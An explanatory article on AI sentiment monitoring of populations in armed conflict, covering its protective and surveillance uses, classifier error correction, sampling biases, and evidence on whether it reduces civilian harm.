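# AI monitoring of population sentiment in armed conflict: protective uses, surveillance and targeting

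## What is population sentiment monitoring?

Population sentiment monitoring means repeatedly estimating a group's attitudes or emotions from its members' communications or survey answers. Armies, intelligence services, peacekeepers and aid agencies do this in war zones, and software now does much of the reading and labelling. For example, after Israel killed Hassan Nasrallah, the leader of the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah, in September 2024, the Israeli military used an Arabic-language chatbot to gauge how the Lebanese public was reacting.

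Sentiment monitoring requires repeated measurements because a single one cannot show change. If 40% of the posts from a town are hostile to the local garrison, an officer who has seen only that figure cannot tell whether the soldiers did something this week or whether the town has always felt that way. In *Understanding and Integrating Local Perceptions in UN Peacekeeping* (2014), the United Nations tells its missions to measure the same indicators at regular intervals so that they can detect changes from a baseline.

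### Aggregates and individual records

Monitoring usually produces aggregate figures about a group, such as the share of a district's residents who express fear. Insecurity Insight's *Tracking Aid Narratives on Social Media* (2026), a briefing for aid agencies in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, contains several. Over two weeks in January 2026, its analysts read 1,112 comments under 39 public posts. Under three posts announcing French and European Union aid money, an estimated 86% of the 211 comments were negative. Under posts about MONUSCO, the UN peacekeeping mission in the country, about 15% of 153 comments were negative, down from roughly 65% the previous August and September. The analysts picked the posts that drew the most comments, so a different mix of posts could account for part of the drop.

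An individual record contains what one person said, when, and from which account or phone number, along with the label that an analyst or a program attached to it. Nearly every aggregate is calculated from such records. Someone had to label 211 separate comments to produce the 86% figure, and calculating it did not delete those records. Insecurity Insight uses only public posts and removes identifying details, but its briefing also quotes comments verbatim in French and Lingala, and searching for a verbatim quotation can sometimes lead to the person who wrote it.

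### How it differs from polling, suspect surveillance and face reading

A pollster puts the same question to a chosen sample of people, which ideally resembles the population. Repeated polls count as population sentiment monitoring under the definition above. Most automated monitoring instead uses whatever people happen to say, so its results describe only those who spoke. The United Nations guidelines warn that views on social media may not represent the population and that the groups most vulnerable in a conflict often have little access to the technology. In the Congolese sample, 87% of the comments were in French and about 1% in Swahili, although Swahili is the common language of much of the war-affected east.

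The tone of social media posts is easily mistaken for the opinion of a population. *OSINT or BULLSHINT?* (2025), a study of tweets about the war in Ukraine, found that negative sentiment predominated after the Russian invasion and took this as a hint of "general pro-Ukrainian sentiment in the population". The study's breakdown makes this inference look weak. Pro-Ukrainian tweets generally scored as positive, since many expressed defiance, while the neutral and pro-Russian ones scored as negative. A negative tone does not show which side a writer supports, and a collection of tweets is not a sample of a population anyway.

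Surveillance of a named suspect gathers material about one person because there is some reason to suspect them, while population sentiment monitoring gathers it about everyone. The output of monitoring may be far less intrusive, a percentage instead of a file, but the collection covers many more people, almost none of whom are suspected of anything.

The kind of emotion recognition that worries most regulators infers anger or fear from a face or a tone of voice. The EU's AI Act bans most uses of biometric data to recognise emotions in workplaces and schools. The Future of Privacy Forum notes in *Red Lines under EU AI Act* that, under official guidelines, the ban does not cover inferring emotions from written text. Phone calls are harder to classify, because a program can analyse the transcript as text or listen for a raised voice, which is closer to reading a face.

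### Where the data come from

The easiest input to collect is public posts, including Facebook comments, messages in open Telegram channels, videos and forum threads. Radio broadcasts are also a public source, and in many war zones they reach more people than the internet does. Murillo, writing from inside the UN's Department of Peace Operations, describes a platform under development there that uses AI to find what the department calls harmful narratives in social media and radio broadcasts.

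Private communications are different because people assume that no army is listening. Normally, only a body with the power to intercept calls and messages can use them in bulk. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, reports that the Israeli signals intelligence unit Unit 8200 has trained a large language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to classify, summarise and answer questions) on millions of intercepted Palestinian conversations. *Social listening tools mapping*, published by the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, lists a tool through which WhatsApp users "donate" the contents of groups they belong to. This is a grey area because the donor agrees to share the messages but the other members of the group may not have.

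People who answer surveys at least know they are being questioned, but they may still adjust their answers if they are unsure who will see them. The United Nations guidelines advise missions to hire outside organisations to conduct interviews, partly because people may answer more honestly when the interviewer is not a peacekeeper. Good surveys are also slow and expensive, which is much of the reason monitors turn to social media posts.

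### Who monitors, and for what stated purpose

Peacekeepers give protection as a main reason for monitoring sentiment. The United Nations guidelines point out that how safe people feel can reveal a problem that no incident report contains. If residents say they feel very safe with a rebel group camped nearby, for example, the mission needs to find out why. Murillo mentions sending more patrols to areas at risk. The same documents also list other purposes. The guidelines include "designing military operations" and correcting bad opinions of the mission among the uses of survey trends. The newer platform should identify both harmful content and the actors who spread it.

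Aid agencies want to know whether a community accepts them. Insecurity Insight links hostile talk online to whether aid workers can reach people and do so safely.

Armed forces describe their aims more broadly. NATO, the Western military alliance, has a programme called the Information Environment Assessment Capability, which monitors public debate continuously. An interviewee in the French Ministry of Armed Forces' *The fight against information threats at NATO* explains that the alliance uses keyword searches to learn about its own reputation and other tools to map who is talking to whom. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Information Environment Assessment Capability Programme Plan Initiated* (2023) says that the programme also offers communication tailored to each audience in order to "inform, persuade, confuse, coerce, distract or deceive", among other things. Under NATO's doctrine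 on information operations, *AJP-10.1* (2023), staff use such assessments to predict the "cognitive impact" of an activity before it happens. Some militaries also monitor opinion at home. Privacy International's *What is Militarisation of Tech?* reports that Mexico's military monitors criticism of the armed forces on social media.

Intelligence services disclose the least about their monitoring. The officer who said he led Unit 8200's project recalled an early hope that AI agents would read all Israeli intelligence every five minutes and predict "who the next terrorist will be". When the journalists asked the Israeli military specific questions, it replied only that professionals use its technology through a rigorous process that ensures the greatest possible accuracy.

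Contractors supply several of these users at once. ADS Group's *Brandwatch and Blackbird.AI to deliver advanced IEAC to NATO* (2026) announces that the two firms will provide NATO with sentiment analysis of public and commercially available data, partly to counter disinformation. Brandwatch is also on UNHCR's published list, which describes it as a product tailored to brand monitoring (tracking what customers think of a company), with some functions for spotting false information. A refugee agency and a military alliance can therefore end up considering the same commercial product.

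### Dual use

Dual use means that one tool or dataset can serve both protective and harmful purposes. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, adds that categories, as well as machinery, move between uses. Software that a rescue service builds to find vulnerable people can be used to flag "suspicious" ones, with little changed except the label.

An army that holds a town might receive a weekly map of how angry residents in each district are at its soldiers. One week, after a series of night raids, the map shows high anger in one district.

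The commander might stop the raids. Even a commander with no concern for the residents has a reason to do so, because an angry population makes an occupier's work harder. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a similar trade-off in the treatment of informants, where detaining children whom soldiers suspect of spying is unlikely to be worth the anger it causes.

A commander could also use monitoring to identify which individuals are angry. Two sources told +972 Magazine that Israeli forces already use smaller language models to identify Palestinians who express anger at the occupation or a wish to attack soldiers or settlers. Intelligence sources said that such tools, together with mass surveillance, had significantly increased the frequency of arrests in the West Bank.

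The army might also keep the raids as they are and try to change the public mood. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools For Obtaining Cognitive Warfare Advantages* presents sentiment analysis of social media as a first step in such an operation. Biddle (2025), in *Pentagon Document*, reports that US Special Operations Command wants AI that can "influence foreign target audiences" and "suppress dissenting arguments". A spokesperson said that humans would oversee any such system and that the command's operations do not target the American public.

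These three responses require different data. To stop the raids, the commander needs only the map. A propaganda campaign also requires some idea of what people are angry about and a way to reach them, but no names. Arrests require individual records. Deleting those records would therefore make arrests harder but have little effect on propaganda, and it would not stop a commander from sending more raids into the reddest district.

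Some systems combine monitoring with messaging. FEDSIM's *IST Pulse Platform* (2021), an order from a US government purchasing office, covers software for Army special operations units that collects posts from the web and sends bulk text messages to local phones. One item adds a licence for twelve months of past phone location data. The recipients include psychological operations groups, which work to influence people, and a civil affairs brigade, which deals with civilians and their needs.

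### Estimating a group's mood and judging a person

Two bodies of law apply to these choices. International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to a war may fight. It forbids them to attack civilians except while those civilians directly participate in hostilities. Human rights law protects privacy, free expression and freedom from arbitrary arrest in both war and peace. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that Israeli military tools in Gaza apparently rely on data that Israel had gathered on residents in violation of human rights law.

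Under both, it matters a great deal whether a system is used to estimate the mood of a group or to judge individuals. Software that is accurate enough to estimate a group's mood can be far too inaccurate to judge the people in it. In a hypothetical district, 1,000 people post online and 100 of them are angry at the army. If the software classifies 90% of the angry people and 90% of the calm people correctly, it flags 90 of the 100 angry people and 90 of the 900 calm ones. The map then shows 18% anger when the true figure is 10%. This is a large error, but an analyst who knows the error rates can correct it, and even one who doesn't will see the figure rise if anger rises. The list of 180 names can't be corrected this way, because half the people on it are calm and the error rates don't show which half. The other half are angry, but anger alone doesn't show that someone has committed a crime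 or plans to.

The European Commission draws much the same line between describing a group and profiling a person. In its 2025 guidelines on the AI Act, it explains that a system may build a profile of a group from past data, but that once the system applies the profile to a specific individual, it is profiling that person. The passage concerns crime prediction, and the Act exempts systems that serve only military purposes.

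Organisations with protective aims hold both aggregate trends and individual records. The United Nations guidelines call for trends, but they also urge peacekeepers at public meetings to record "who said what about which topic". This is sensible, because a mission cannot weigh an opinion without knowing whether it came from the mayor or from a displaced farmer. But the notes are still individual records, and local armed groups might want to read them. *Responsible Management and Use of Data*, a study of UN peace operations, lists the accidental disclosure of confidential data among the ways a mission can put civilians at risk.

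## How does software measure a population's mood?

Analysts and their software turn messages into a map of public mood in six steps: they collect the messages, transcribe speech and translate the text, label each message, assign it to a place and a group, weight the results to match the population, and display them. Armies rarely publish how they do this. Driscoll and Steinert-Threlkeld (2020), in *Social media and Russian territorial irredentism*, used most of these steps to reconstruct what a Russian intelligence analyst could have learned from Twitter about Russian speakers in Ukraine in 2014. They have no evidence that Russia did this, but their account helps show where errors arise and how much personal information each step requires.

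### From messages to a map

Collection starts with choosing which data to exclude. Driscoll and Steinert-Threlkeld requested only tweets with GPS coordinates, which gave them 6.9 million from Ukraine between late February and late August 2014. They then kept only Russian-language tweets containing a word typical of either the Kremlin's version of events, that fascists had seized power in Kyiv, or the Ukrainian government's, that terrorists were attacking the east. That left 5,328 tweets, fewer than one in a thousand, from 1,339 accounts.

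The choice of filter changed the result. About 85% of the tweets that the keywords picked out were anti-Kremlin. The researchers then trained a program on these tweets and ran it on the whole collection. The program found many tweets that the keywords had missed, and the anti-Kremlin share fell to about 65%.

Even a minimal collection program stores data that can be traced to the account behind a post. The program in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools For Obtaining Cognitive Warfare Advantages* saves only each post's text and ID number, but the ID can be used to find the post and the account that published it. Driscoll and Steinert-Threlkeld also had the posts' coordinates.

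Phone calls, voice messages and radio broadcasts usually have to become text before a program can label them. The recording, transcript and translation are separate copies of the same conversation, so deleting one leaves the other two. Errors in transcription or translation also carry through to every later stage. *AHaSIS* (Alharbi, Chafik and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which machine translation often distorted the sentiment of Arabic reviews, and classifiers trained on original text did better than those trained on translations. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) explains that translation is harder for language models than classification, especially in languages with little written material online, because the model has to produce text as well as understand it. It is therefore probably better to label messages in the original language and translate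 only those an analyst needs to read.

The label can describe either sentiment or stance. Sentiment analysis marks a text as positive, negative or neutral, or names an emotion. Stance detection marks whether the text supports or opposes a particular person, group or policy. An army usually wants to know stance, which sentiment alone doesn't reveal. But sentiment is easier to measure, and many tools measure only that.

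The label is added to the stored record, but a text can be labelled without its writer's name. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) replaced all usernames with placeholders before anyone labelled the tweets, which were in Setswana, a language of South Africa and Botswana.

Analysts next have to decide where each message comes from and whose opinion it represents. Few posts carry coordinates, so they may have to rely on the user's profile, the phone network or the language of the post. Driscoll and Steinert-Threlkeld had coordinates, but too few hand-labelled tweets to map areas smaller than an oblast, a Ukrainian region.

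Language is a poor guide to location. *Arabic Dialect Classification using RNNs, Transformers, and Large Language Models* (2025) tested how well programs identify the Arabic dialect of a text. The best trained model was right 65% of the time, and the best of three LLMs, working without examples, was right 31% of the time. Abdulmumin and colleagues used software to find tweets in Setswana, and for 30% of the tweets they kept, the software's first guess was another language, mostly the closely related Northern Sotho. The guess goes into the record whether or not it is correct, and in a civil war, a record of someone's presumed region or ethnic group can be more dangerous to that person than the opinion recorded with it.

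Pollsters use weighting to make a lopsided sample resemble the population. If men under 35 make up 20% of adults but write 60% of the posts, each of their posts should count for a third as much as normal, and everyone else's should count double. To do this, an analyst needs to know the age and sex of the people posting. Driscoll and Steinert-Threlkeld searched for every user in their hand-labelled sample on Google, Facebook and the Russian network VKontakte (VK). The sample seemed somewhat young and male, but they could not identify many of the users.

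An analyst also needs to know who lives in each district, which is hard to find out during a war. More than a million Ukrainians fled their homes in the first year of fighting, and the researchers took the population figures for another map from the 2001 census.

One study avoided weighting by comparing each region's share of pro-Kremlin tweets with its share of all Russian-language tweets. In one period Crimea produced 4.3% of all Russian-language tweets but 10.9% of the pro-Kremlin ones, about two and a half times as many as its overall activity would predict. This method adjusts for differences in tweet volume between regions, but not for differences between people who tweet and the rest of a region's population.

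Counting people instead of posts also requires account data. The hand-labelled tweets averaged about four per account, and if one angry resident posts fifty times, a program has to link all fifty posts to the same author. Making an aggregate more accurate therefore tends to require more information about individuals. This makes it harder to keep protective monitoring separate from surveillance, because a conscientious analyst has a legitimate reason to build the sort of file that a secret police would want.

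The display is usually a coloured map or a line chart. It needn't contain any personal data, but if it links to the underlying posts, clicking on a district retrieves them all, along with any personal data they contain. Colour also hides the amount of evidence, so a region with twelve posts can look the same as one with twelve thousand. In the Ukrainian study, Crimea stood far apart from every other region in the hand-labelled data but not in the larger machine-labelled set, a discrepancy that an analyst with only one of the charts would not have seen.

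### Trained classifiers and large language models

The simplest labelling programs add up scores from a word list, in which "amazing" might be positive and "destroyed" negative. A trained classifier learns which patterns go with which label from several hundred or several thousand messages that people have labelled. An LLM can start from a written instruction, with a few examples or none, so an army that enters a new region can begin labelling the same day. This is risky, because nobody can know how often the model is wrong without checking it against local messages labelled by hand.

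Tests of these methods often use the F1 score, which combines the share of a program's flags that are correct with the share of relevant messages it finds. A perfect score is 1, or 100 on some scales. Alharbi and colleagues ran a competition to classify hotel reviews in Saudi and Moroccan Arabic. The winning team trained three Arabic models on the task, combined them and scored 0.81. Teams using GPT-4o, an LLM from OpenAI, scored between 0.69 and 0.76, depending on how they wrote their prompts, while three Arabic-focused LLMs scored between 0.65 and 0.70 when given no examples. The organisers had translated the reviews from standard Arabic into the dialects and had native speakers check them, so the text was probably tidier than Telegram messages written during a bombardment.

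LLMs compare better with smaller models when labelled examples are scarce. *BARRAC* (Almutairi, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) gave each program only 100 labelled examples per task. On Arabic sentiment, GPT-4o scored 72.5 out of 100, against 65.6 for the researchers' own far smaller model. The smaller model was slightly ahead on two sarcasm tests and two dialect identification tests, and the two models' averages were nearly identical. In Setswana, Abdulmumin and colleagues found that GPT-5, given a few examples, scored 62.2, better than smaller models they had trained on their data.

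GPT-4o came out in 2024, and the much stronger models now available may not have its deficit in the hotel reviews. The low Setswana score is harder to dismiss because it comes from a newer model.

Differences in a model's accuracy between dialects matter more to a commander than its average accuracy, because they can make one district look angrier than another. *DialectalArabicMMLU* (2025) tested 19 LLMs on the same exam questions in five Arabic dialects and found that performance varied substantially between them. In the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, Google's Gemini 2.0 identified the topic of a text about as well in Swahili or Amharic as in English, but results were weakest in languages with few online resources, such as Wolof. Neither test measured sentiment, but a model that misunderstands a dialect will probably misjudge the mood of its speakers.

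Two tools can also disagree about the same messages. *Sentiment Analysis for Defence Ecosystem and Armed Forces* (Gupta, Kumar and Ojjela, 2025) examines tweets about Agnipath, an Indian military recruitment scheme. Human readers judged 35% of the tweets positive and 30% neutral. VADER, a word-list program, rated 45% positive, and a newer language model rated 40% positive. Combining the two gave 45% positive and 15% neutral. Gupta and colleagues call the combination the most accurate, although its figures were the furthest from the human count.

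Human labels are also an uncertain standard. Abdulmumin and colleagues had three native speakers label every tweet. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, where 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed most often over whether a tweet was negative or neutral, partly because political talk in Setswana is often indirect or ironic. A program's error rate is unclear on messages that native speakers read differently.

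LLMs can also give inconsistent results when a measurement is repeated. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, asked Microsoft's Copilot about its military uses and got somewhat different answers when they repeated the conversation on another day. If the model behind a sentiment map changes from one week to the next, the public mood may appear to change even when it hasn't. Relabelling the same set of old posts every week would reveal changes caused by the model.

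### Correcting for classifier error

To correct an aggregate figure for a classifier's mistakes, analysts need the classifier's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of hostile people whom the program labels hostile, and specificity is the share of everyone else whom it labels not hostile. Analysts estimate both by labelling a sample by hand and comparing their labels with the program's. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, an LLM caught 61 of 70 true cases and correctly rejected 91 of 94 others, which gives a sensitivity of 0.87 and a specificity of 0.97.

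If the true hostile share is p, the program will flag p × sensitivity, the hostile people it catches, plus (1 − p) × (1 − specificity), the others it flags by mistake. The analyst sees only the total, q. Solving for p gives:

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) traces this formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen.

Suppose an army monitors a northern and a southern district, each with 1,000 residents who post online, and 30% of those residents in each district are hostile to the army. The program's sensitivity is 0.80 in both districts. Its specificity is 0.90 in the north but only 0.70 in the south, where it handles the local dialect badly and often misclassifies ordinary bluntness as anger.

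| | Northern district | Southern district |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile residents flagged | 240 | 240 |
| Hostile residents missed | 60 | 60 |
| Other residents wrongly flagged | 70 | 210 |
| Other residents correctly not flagged | 630 | 490 |
| Measured hostile share (q) | 31% | 45% |
| Corrected hostile share (p) | 30% | 30% |

On the uncorrected map, the south looks about one and a half times as hostile as the north, and a commander might send more patrols there only because of its dialect. The correction removes the difference, giving (0.31 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.21 / 0.70 = 30% in the north and (0.45 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.50 = 30% in the south.

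Of the 450 people flagged in the south, 210 are not hostile. As in the earlier example, the list of names can't be corrected, because the formula doesn't show which people were wrongly flagged.

The correction works only with the right error rates. If the analyst tested the program in the north and applied those rates to the south, the corrected figure for the south would be (0.45 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.70 = 50%, which is worse than making no correction. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* acknowledges that its own estimates are limited because the formula assumes the same sensitivity and specificity throughout the data. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) adds that the correction will be inaccurate if a program makes more mistakes on some kinds of content than on others. An army should therefore test the program separately for each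 dialect, and again when people start talking about something new.

Testing takes a lot of hand-labelling. If the analyst knows only that specificity in the south is between 0.65 and 0.75, the corrected share could be anything from 22% to 36%. Even estimating specificity that precisely requires about 320 hand-labelled posts in the southern dialect from people who are not hostile. The formula fails for rare attitudes, because false alarms can outnumber true cases.

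Uncorrected figures also understate change. A real 10-point rise in hostility would appear as 7 points in the north and 5 in the south, so the warning would be weakest in the district where the software performs worst.

The corrections can be large. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) applied an LLM to 2,977 British police incident logs. Correction lowered the estimated share with signs of mental ill health from 29.4% to 22.9%, and the share with signs of homelessness from 9.7% to 2.9%. In *AraCrypto-ML* (2026), a study of Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency, correction lowered the estimated share of educational posts from 23.3% to 19.5%. However, treating one human annotator's labels as the truth gave a corrected figure of 12.7%, while using another's gave 24.0%. If an army has a single interpreter check its software, the corrected estimates may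 reflect that interpreter's labeling habits.

### Errors that the formula cannot fix

Even a perfectly accurate classifier can measure sentiment only in the messages it is given. *Israel-Hamas war through Telegram, Reddit and Twitter* (2025) reports that about 73% of internet users in the Palestinian territories use Telegram, but cautions that the platform does not fully represent Palestinians. The figure also excludes people without internet access. The choice of platform can skew the result too. Driscoll and Steinert-Threlkeld avoided VK because its users in Ukraine leaned towards Russia, and Facebook because its users leaned the other way. Weighting by age and sex does little to correct this, because people who post about politics may have different views from people of the same age and sex who don't.

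Internet shutdowns make the problem worse because they rarely affect everyone equally. Suppose 60% of people in one town are hostile and 20% in another of the same size, for an average of 40%. If the army cuts off the internet in the more hostile town, the measured figure drops to 20%, although no one has changed their mind. Bans on particular platforms can have a similar effect. According to *Opponents and proponents of the war in Ukraine in Russian social media* (2023), many supporters of the war moved to VK after Russia banned Facebook and Instagram in 2022. Their arrival would have made VK look more pro-war even if opinion in Russia had stayed the same.

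People also arrive because of the fighting. Driscoll and Steinert-Threlkeld think volunteer journalists who came to the front line in Luhansk changed the mix of tweets from the region.

Automated accounts, or bots, can create the appearance of a public mood. The two researchers found only 24 bots when they inspected accounts by hand. Their conclusions held when they removed accounts with suspiciously high activity or unusual follower numbers. They admit that a sophisticated operation, prepared years in advance, could have fooled them.

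Sarcasm causes some of the classifier's errors, and the formula can correct for these if the test sample contains as much sarcasm as the messages. But people may become more sarcastic after an outrage, in which case the old error rates no longer apply. The word-list program in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools For Obtaining Cognitive Warfare Advantages* gave a sarcastic post about friendship with Russia a score of +0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1. It gave a post about Russia destroying a cathedral in Odesa only −0.2. Newer programs handle sarcasm better, but the best scores on the sarcasm tests in *BARRAC* were only between 67 and 69 out of 100.

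Fear is the hardest of these problems because it changes what people write. After Russian troops took Crimea, Twitter users there produced far more pro-Kremlin tweets than expected in the hand-labelled data. Driscoll and Steinert-Threlkeld suggest that many Crimeans may have welcomed Russia, that Russian operatives may have written some of the tweets, and that opponents may have gone silent once soldiers arrived. Supporters of Russia elsewhere in Ukraine may also have kept quiet for fear of the Ukrainian authorities, which would make Crimea stand out more. The data can't separate these explanations. For the commander who has ordered night raids, a district can therefore turn from red to green because its residents have become too frightened to complain.

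Fear can distort survey answers too. Elinder, Erixson and Hammar (2024), in *How has the war in Ukraine affected Russian sentiments?*, used polls by Gallup and by the Levada Center, an independent Russian institute. In Levada's polls, support for Vladimir Putin rose by 13 percentage points between February and March 2022, just after the full-scale invasion. To check whether fear explained the rise, they looked at less sensitive questions. Optimism about the future also rose, fewer people wanted to move abroad, and answers such as "don't know" did not increase.

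This evidence is reasonable but not conclusive, because frightened people might also think it wise to sound optimistic and say they didn't want to emigrate. The polling from September 2022 is more persuasive. Support for Putin, optimism and support for the military's actions all fell when he announced a partial mobilisation, so at least some Russians were still willing to tell a pollster they were unhappy. Trends can therefore be informative even when people exaggerate their loyalty, provided that the level of fear stays about the same. It probably did not stay the same around the invasion, because the government was tightening its restrictions on speech.

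People can also hide their views in countries that aren't dictatorships. Re: Russia's *Coercive Cohesion* (2023) found signs of distorted or simplified answers in Ukrainian wartime polls and warns that social pressure, as well as repression, can make a country look more united than it is.

### Comparisons with surveys

Few studies have tested social media estimates against surveys in places where armies operate. D3, a polling company, describes one it conducted in Kenya in 2021 with a cadet at West Point, the US military academy. Interviewers questioned a random national sample of 1,061 adults face to face. The cadet collected nearly six million tweets from Kenya and used VADER to score the sentiment of the usable ones on the survey's topics. The cadet found no statistically significant correlation between the survey answers and the sentiment of the tweets. Over half of Kenyan Twitter users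 were between 18 and 29, so the cadet repeated the comparison with survey respondents of that age, and again found no significant correlation.

The result is stronger evidence against simple tools than against monitoring in general. VADER is a word list designed for English, and a current LLM would presumably read Kenyan tweets much better. A comparison across a few survey topics may also miss a moderate correlation. Other caveats are that D3 sells surveys and that Kenya was not an active war zone. Still, the age comparison suggests that weighting alone would not have corrected the estimate.

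Results were more favourable in Colombia, where voters initially rejected a peace agreement with the country's largest rebel group. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Study shows social media an effective tool for predicting voting outcomes*, Twitter data may have captured voters' polarisation better than traditional polls did. The researchers' model used much more than whether tweets sounded positive, including the volume of tweets, the variety of hashtags and the popularity of the people posting. The researchers also already knew the result of the vote, which made their task easier than predicting one.

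Grynkewich, Cabayan and colleagues (2018) gave the US military similar advice in *What Do Others Think and How Do We Know*, a white paper for the Joint Staff. They recommended combining social media with other sources and called surveys "critical" because social media users select themselves. But face-to-face surveys require an area safe enough for interviewers. Driscoll and Steinert-Threlkeld knew of no public polls from Crimea, Luhansk or Donetsk during the months they studied, so they had nothing to check their maps against in the areas of fighting and occupation.

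## Can it reduce harm to civilians?

The argument that monitoring population sentiment can protect civilians depends on four claims. Monitoring must reveal harm or fear that commanders or aid agencies would otherwise miss, it must do so early enough for them to respond, someone with authority must act on the information, and the action must make civilians safer. If each claim held 70% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold about 24% of the time.

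In the earlier example, a district turned red on a commander's map after a series of night raids. The map can protect civilians only if the commander works out, before the next raids, that the earlier ones caused the anger. The commander must also be willing to stop the raids and have a less dangerous way to do the same job.

### What attitudes reveal about harm

Residents know things about a military operation that its commander may not, such as who was in the house next door and whether the soldiers stole anything. But their opinion of an army doesn't depend only on how much harm it does.

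For *Distinction, Necessity, and Proportionality*, Dill interviewed 87 Afghans in Kabul who had been injured or had lost relatives in attacks by the international coalition. They lived in two camps for displaced people and had fled the southern provinces of Helmand and Kandahar. Seventy believed the coalition had not meant to harm civilians, 14 believed it had, and three were unsure. Of the 70, 24 blamed only the Taliban or another armed group, 41 blamed both sides, and only two blamed the coalition alone.

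A program that searched for hostility to the coalition could have missed those 24 people, more than a quarter of the group, even though coalition attacks had injured them or killed their relatives. Dill does not claim that her interviewees represent Afghans in general, so the proportion may differ elsewhere. But she deliberately chose people who had good reason to be angry, and serious harm did not always make even them angry at the force that caused it.

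The interviews also contained information that a sentiment score would lose. Fifty-one of the 70 thought the coalition could have avoided the harm by taking more care. One accepted that the Americans were defending themselves but said they "could have used a bomb with less fire". A program might record this as a mildly negative comment about US forces, but the full sentence is much more useful to a commander because it identifies something to change.

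Evidence from Mosul is more favourable to monitoring. Iraqi forces and a US-led coalition retook the city from the armed group Islamic State (IS) in 2016 and 2017, in a battle that killed at least 11,000 civilians. In the east, an elite Iraqi unit fought from house to house under orders to limit civilian casualties. In the west, the less disciplined Federal Police led the fighting and relied heavily on artillery and air strikes. About eight months after the battle, Iraqi interviewers asked a random sample of 1,458 residents how likely each of three Iraqi forces would be to kill innocent civilians in a future conflict.

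Residents of the west were eight percentage points more likely to report a death in their household. They also rated Iraqi forces about 0.17 points worse on the answer scale, after the researchers adjusted for differences between the residents and neighbourhoods on the two sides. The gap in ratings barely changed when they also adjusted for harm to each respondent's home and family, based on interviews and satellite images of damaged buildings. Residents who had seen Iraqi forces looting also thought worse of them.

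So people's attitudes may contain information about soldiers' conduct that casualty counts and satellite images lack. But the gap was small, and the battle's two phases differed in too many ways to tell which difference mattered. Part of the gap may reflect sectarian distrust, because most Moslawis are Sunni and most of the Federal Police were Shia. An analyst who saw only a map of hostility could easily mistake that distrust for evidence of abuse, or the reverse.

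### Warnings that come too late

The Mosul survey came far too late to influence the battle. Software can label posts within minutes, but much of the harm armies do to civilians results from what soldiers fail to notice just before they fire.

*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) draws on about 2,000 incidents that the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), a US research organisation, had examined. It identifies two main causes of civilian harm. Soldiers mistook civilians for combatants, or they attacked a real military target and hit civilians nearby, whose presence they usually had not anticipated. One of the most frequent problems in recent US operations was that civilians moved into the target area around the time of the attack.

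The report recommends four uses of AI as starting points:

- alerting operators when people enter the target area
- comparing new images with those used to estimate the risk to civilians, in case something has changed
- warning that a civilian vehicle has been confused with the one that soldiers were tracking
- recognising protective symbols, such as a red cross on a hospital

All four concern who or what is in front of the weapon rather than what the population feels. Sentiment analysis is mentioned only in passing, among dozens of technologies that might help. Lewis and Ilachinski come closest to proposing its use in a passage on "tactical patience", which means taking more time to check a target when the situation allows. They list sentiment analysis of social networks alongside sensors and crowdsourced maps as ways to understand the situation better, but they don't explain how knowing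 the mood of a district would help a soldier decide whether to fire. They also matched technologies to protective measures using their own judgement, without testing them.

A US drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 killed ten civilians after the military mistook a car driven by an aid worker for a suicide bomber's. Even a perfect measure of public feeling in Kabul would not have shown who was in the car. Lewis and Ilachinski suggest that an alert about people entering the courtyard might have given the operators reason to pause, as might a record of civilian sites, since the car had stopped at an aid organisation's premises that day.

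Morais Figueiredo and Lewis reach similar conclusions in *Leveraging Data to Reduce Civilian Harm during Military Operations in Populated Areas*, a November 2025 report from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). They want armies to collect data on where civilians are, which services depend on which power and water lines, where displaced people are moving, and what harm earlier attacks did. The tools they suggest include sensors, image recognition and systems that combine information from aid organisations with military maps, but not sentiment monitoring. Larry Lewis co-wrote both reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent authors would be.

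The UNIDIR report supports an international declaration on explosive weapons that recognises psychological trauma as an indirect effect of their use. On that view, widespread fear is itself a harm, and an army would have a reason to measure it even if it learned nothing about casualties by doing so. A mental health survey would probably measure fear better than analysing the tone of social media posts.

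Monitoring is more likely to be timely where soldiers repeat the same harmful practice for weeks, as can happen at checkpoints. According to Lewis and Ilachinski, US forces in Iraq caused more than 500 civilian casualties in the first half of 2005 by firing on people or vehicles that seemed threatening, mostly at checkpoints and from convoys. Detecting a rise in fear around particular checkpoints could in principle have given commanders an early reason to investigate.

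### Whether commanders act

Research from Iraq supports the earlier point that an angry population makes an army's work harder. Dill describes a study by Luke Condra and Jacob Shapiro that compared when and where civilian casualties and insurgent attacks occurred. It concluded that people punished the coalition for civilian casualties by supporting the insurgency. Lewis and Ilachinski recount that in Afghanistan, the head of US Central Command called civilian harm a "toxic" issue that threatened the campaign's aims, and this concern led to practical changes. Public anger therefore influenced the military, but Afghan leaders had been expressing alarm openly, so nobody needed software to detect it.

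In the Mosul campaign, protecting civilians conflicted with other aims. Careful fighting in the east depleted the elite Iraqi unit by about 75%. Around the end of that phase, the coalition relaxed its rules so that lower-ranking commanders could call in air strikes faster and with less oversight. It also decided to surround and destroy the IS fighters in the west, despite an earlier proposal to let them withdraw into the desert, away from civilians. Several residents later told interviewers that such a withdrawal would have avoided much of the harm. This view would not have given the planners new information, because they had already considered the idea and rejected it.

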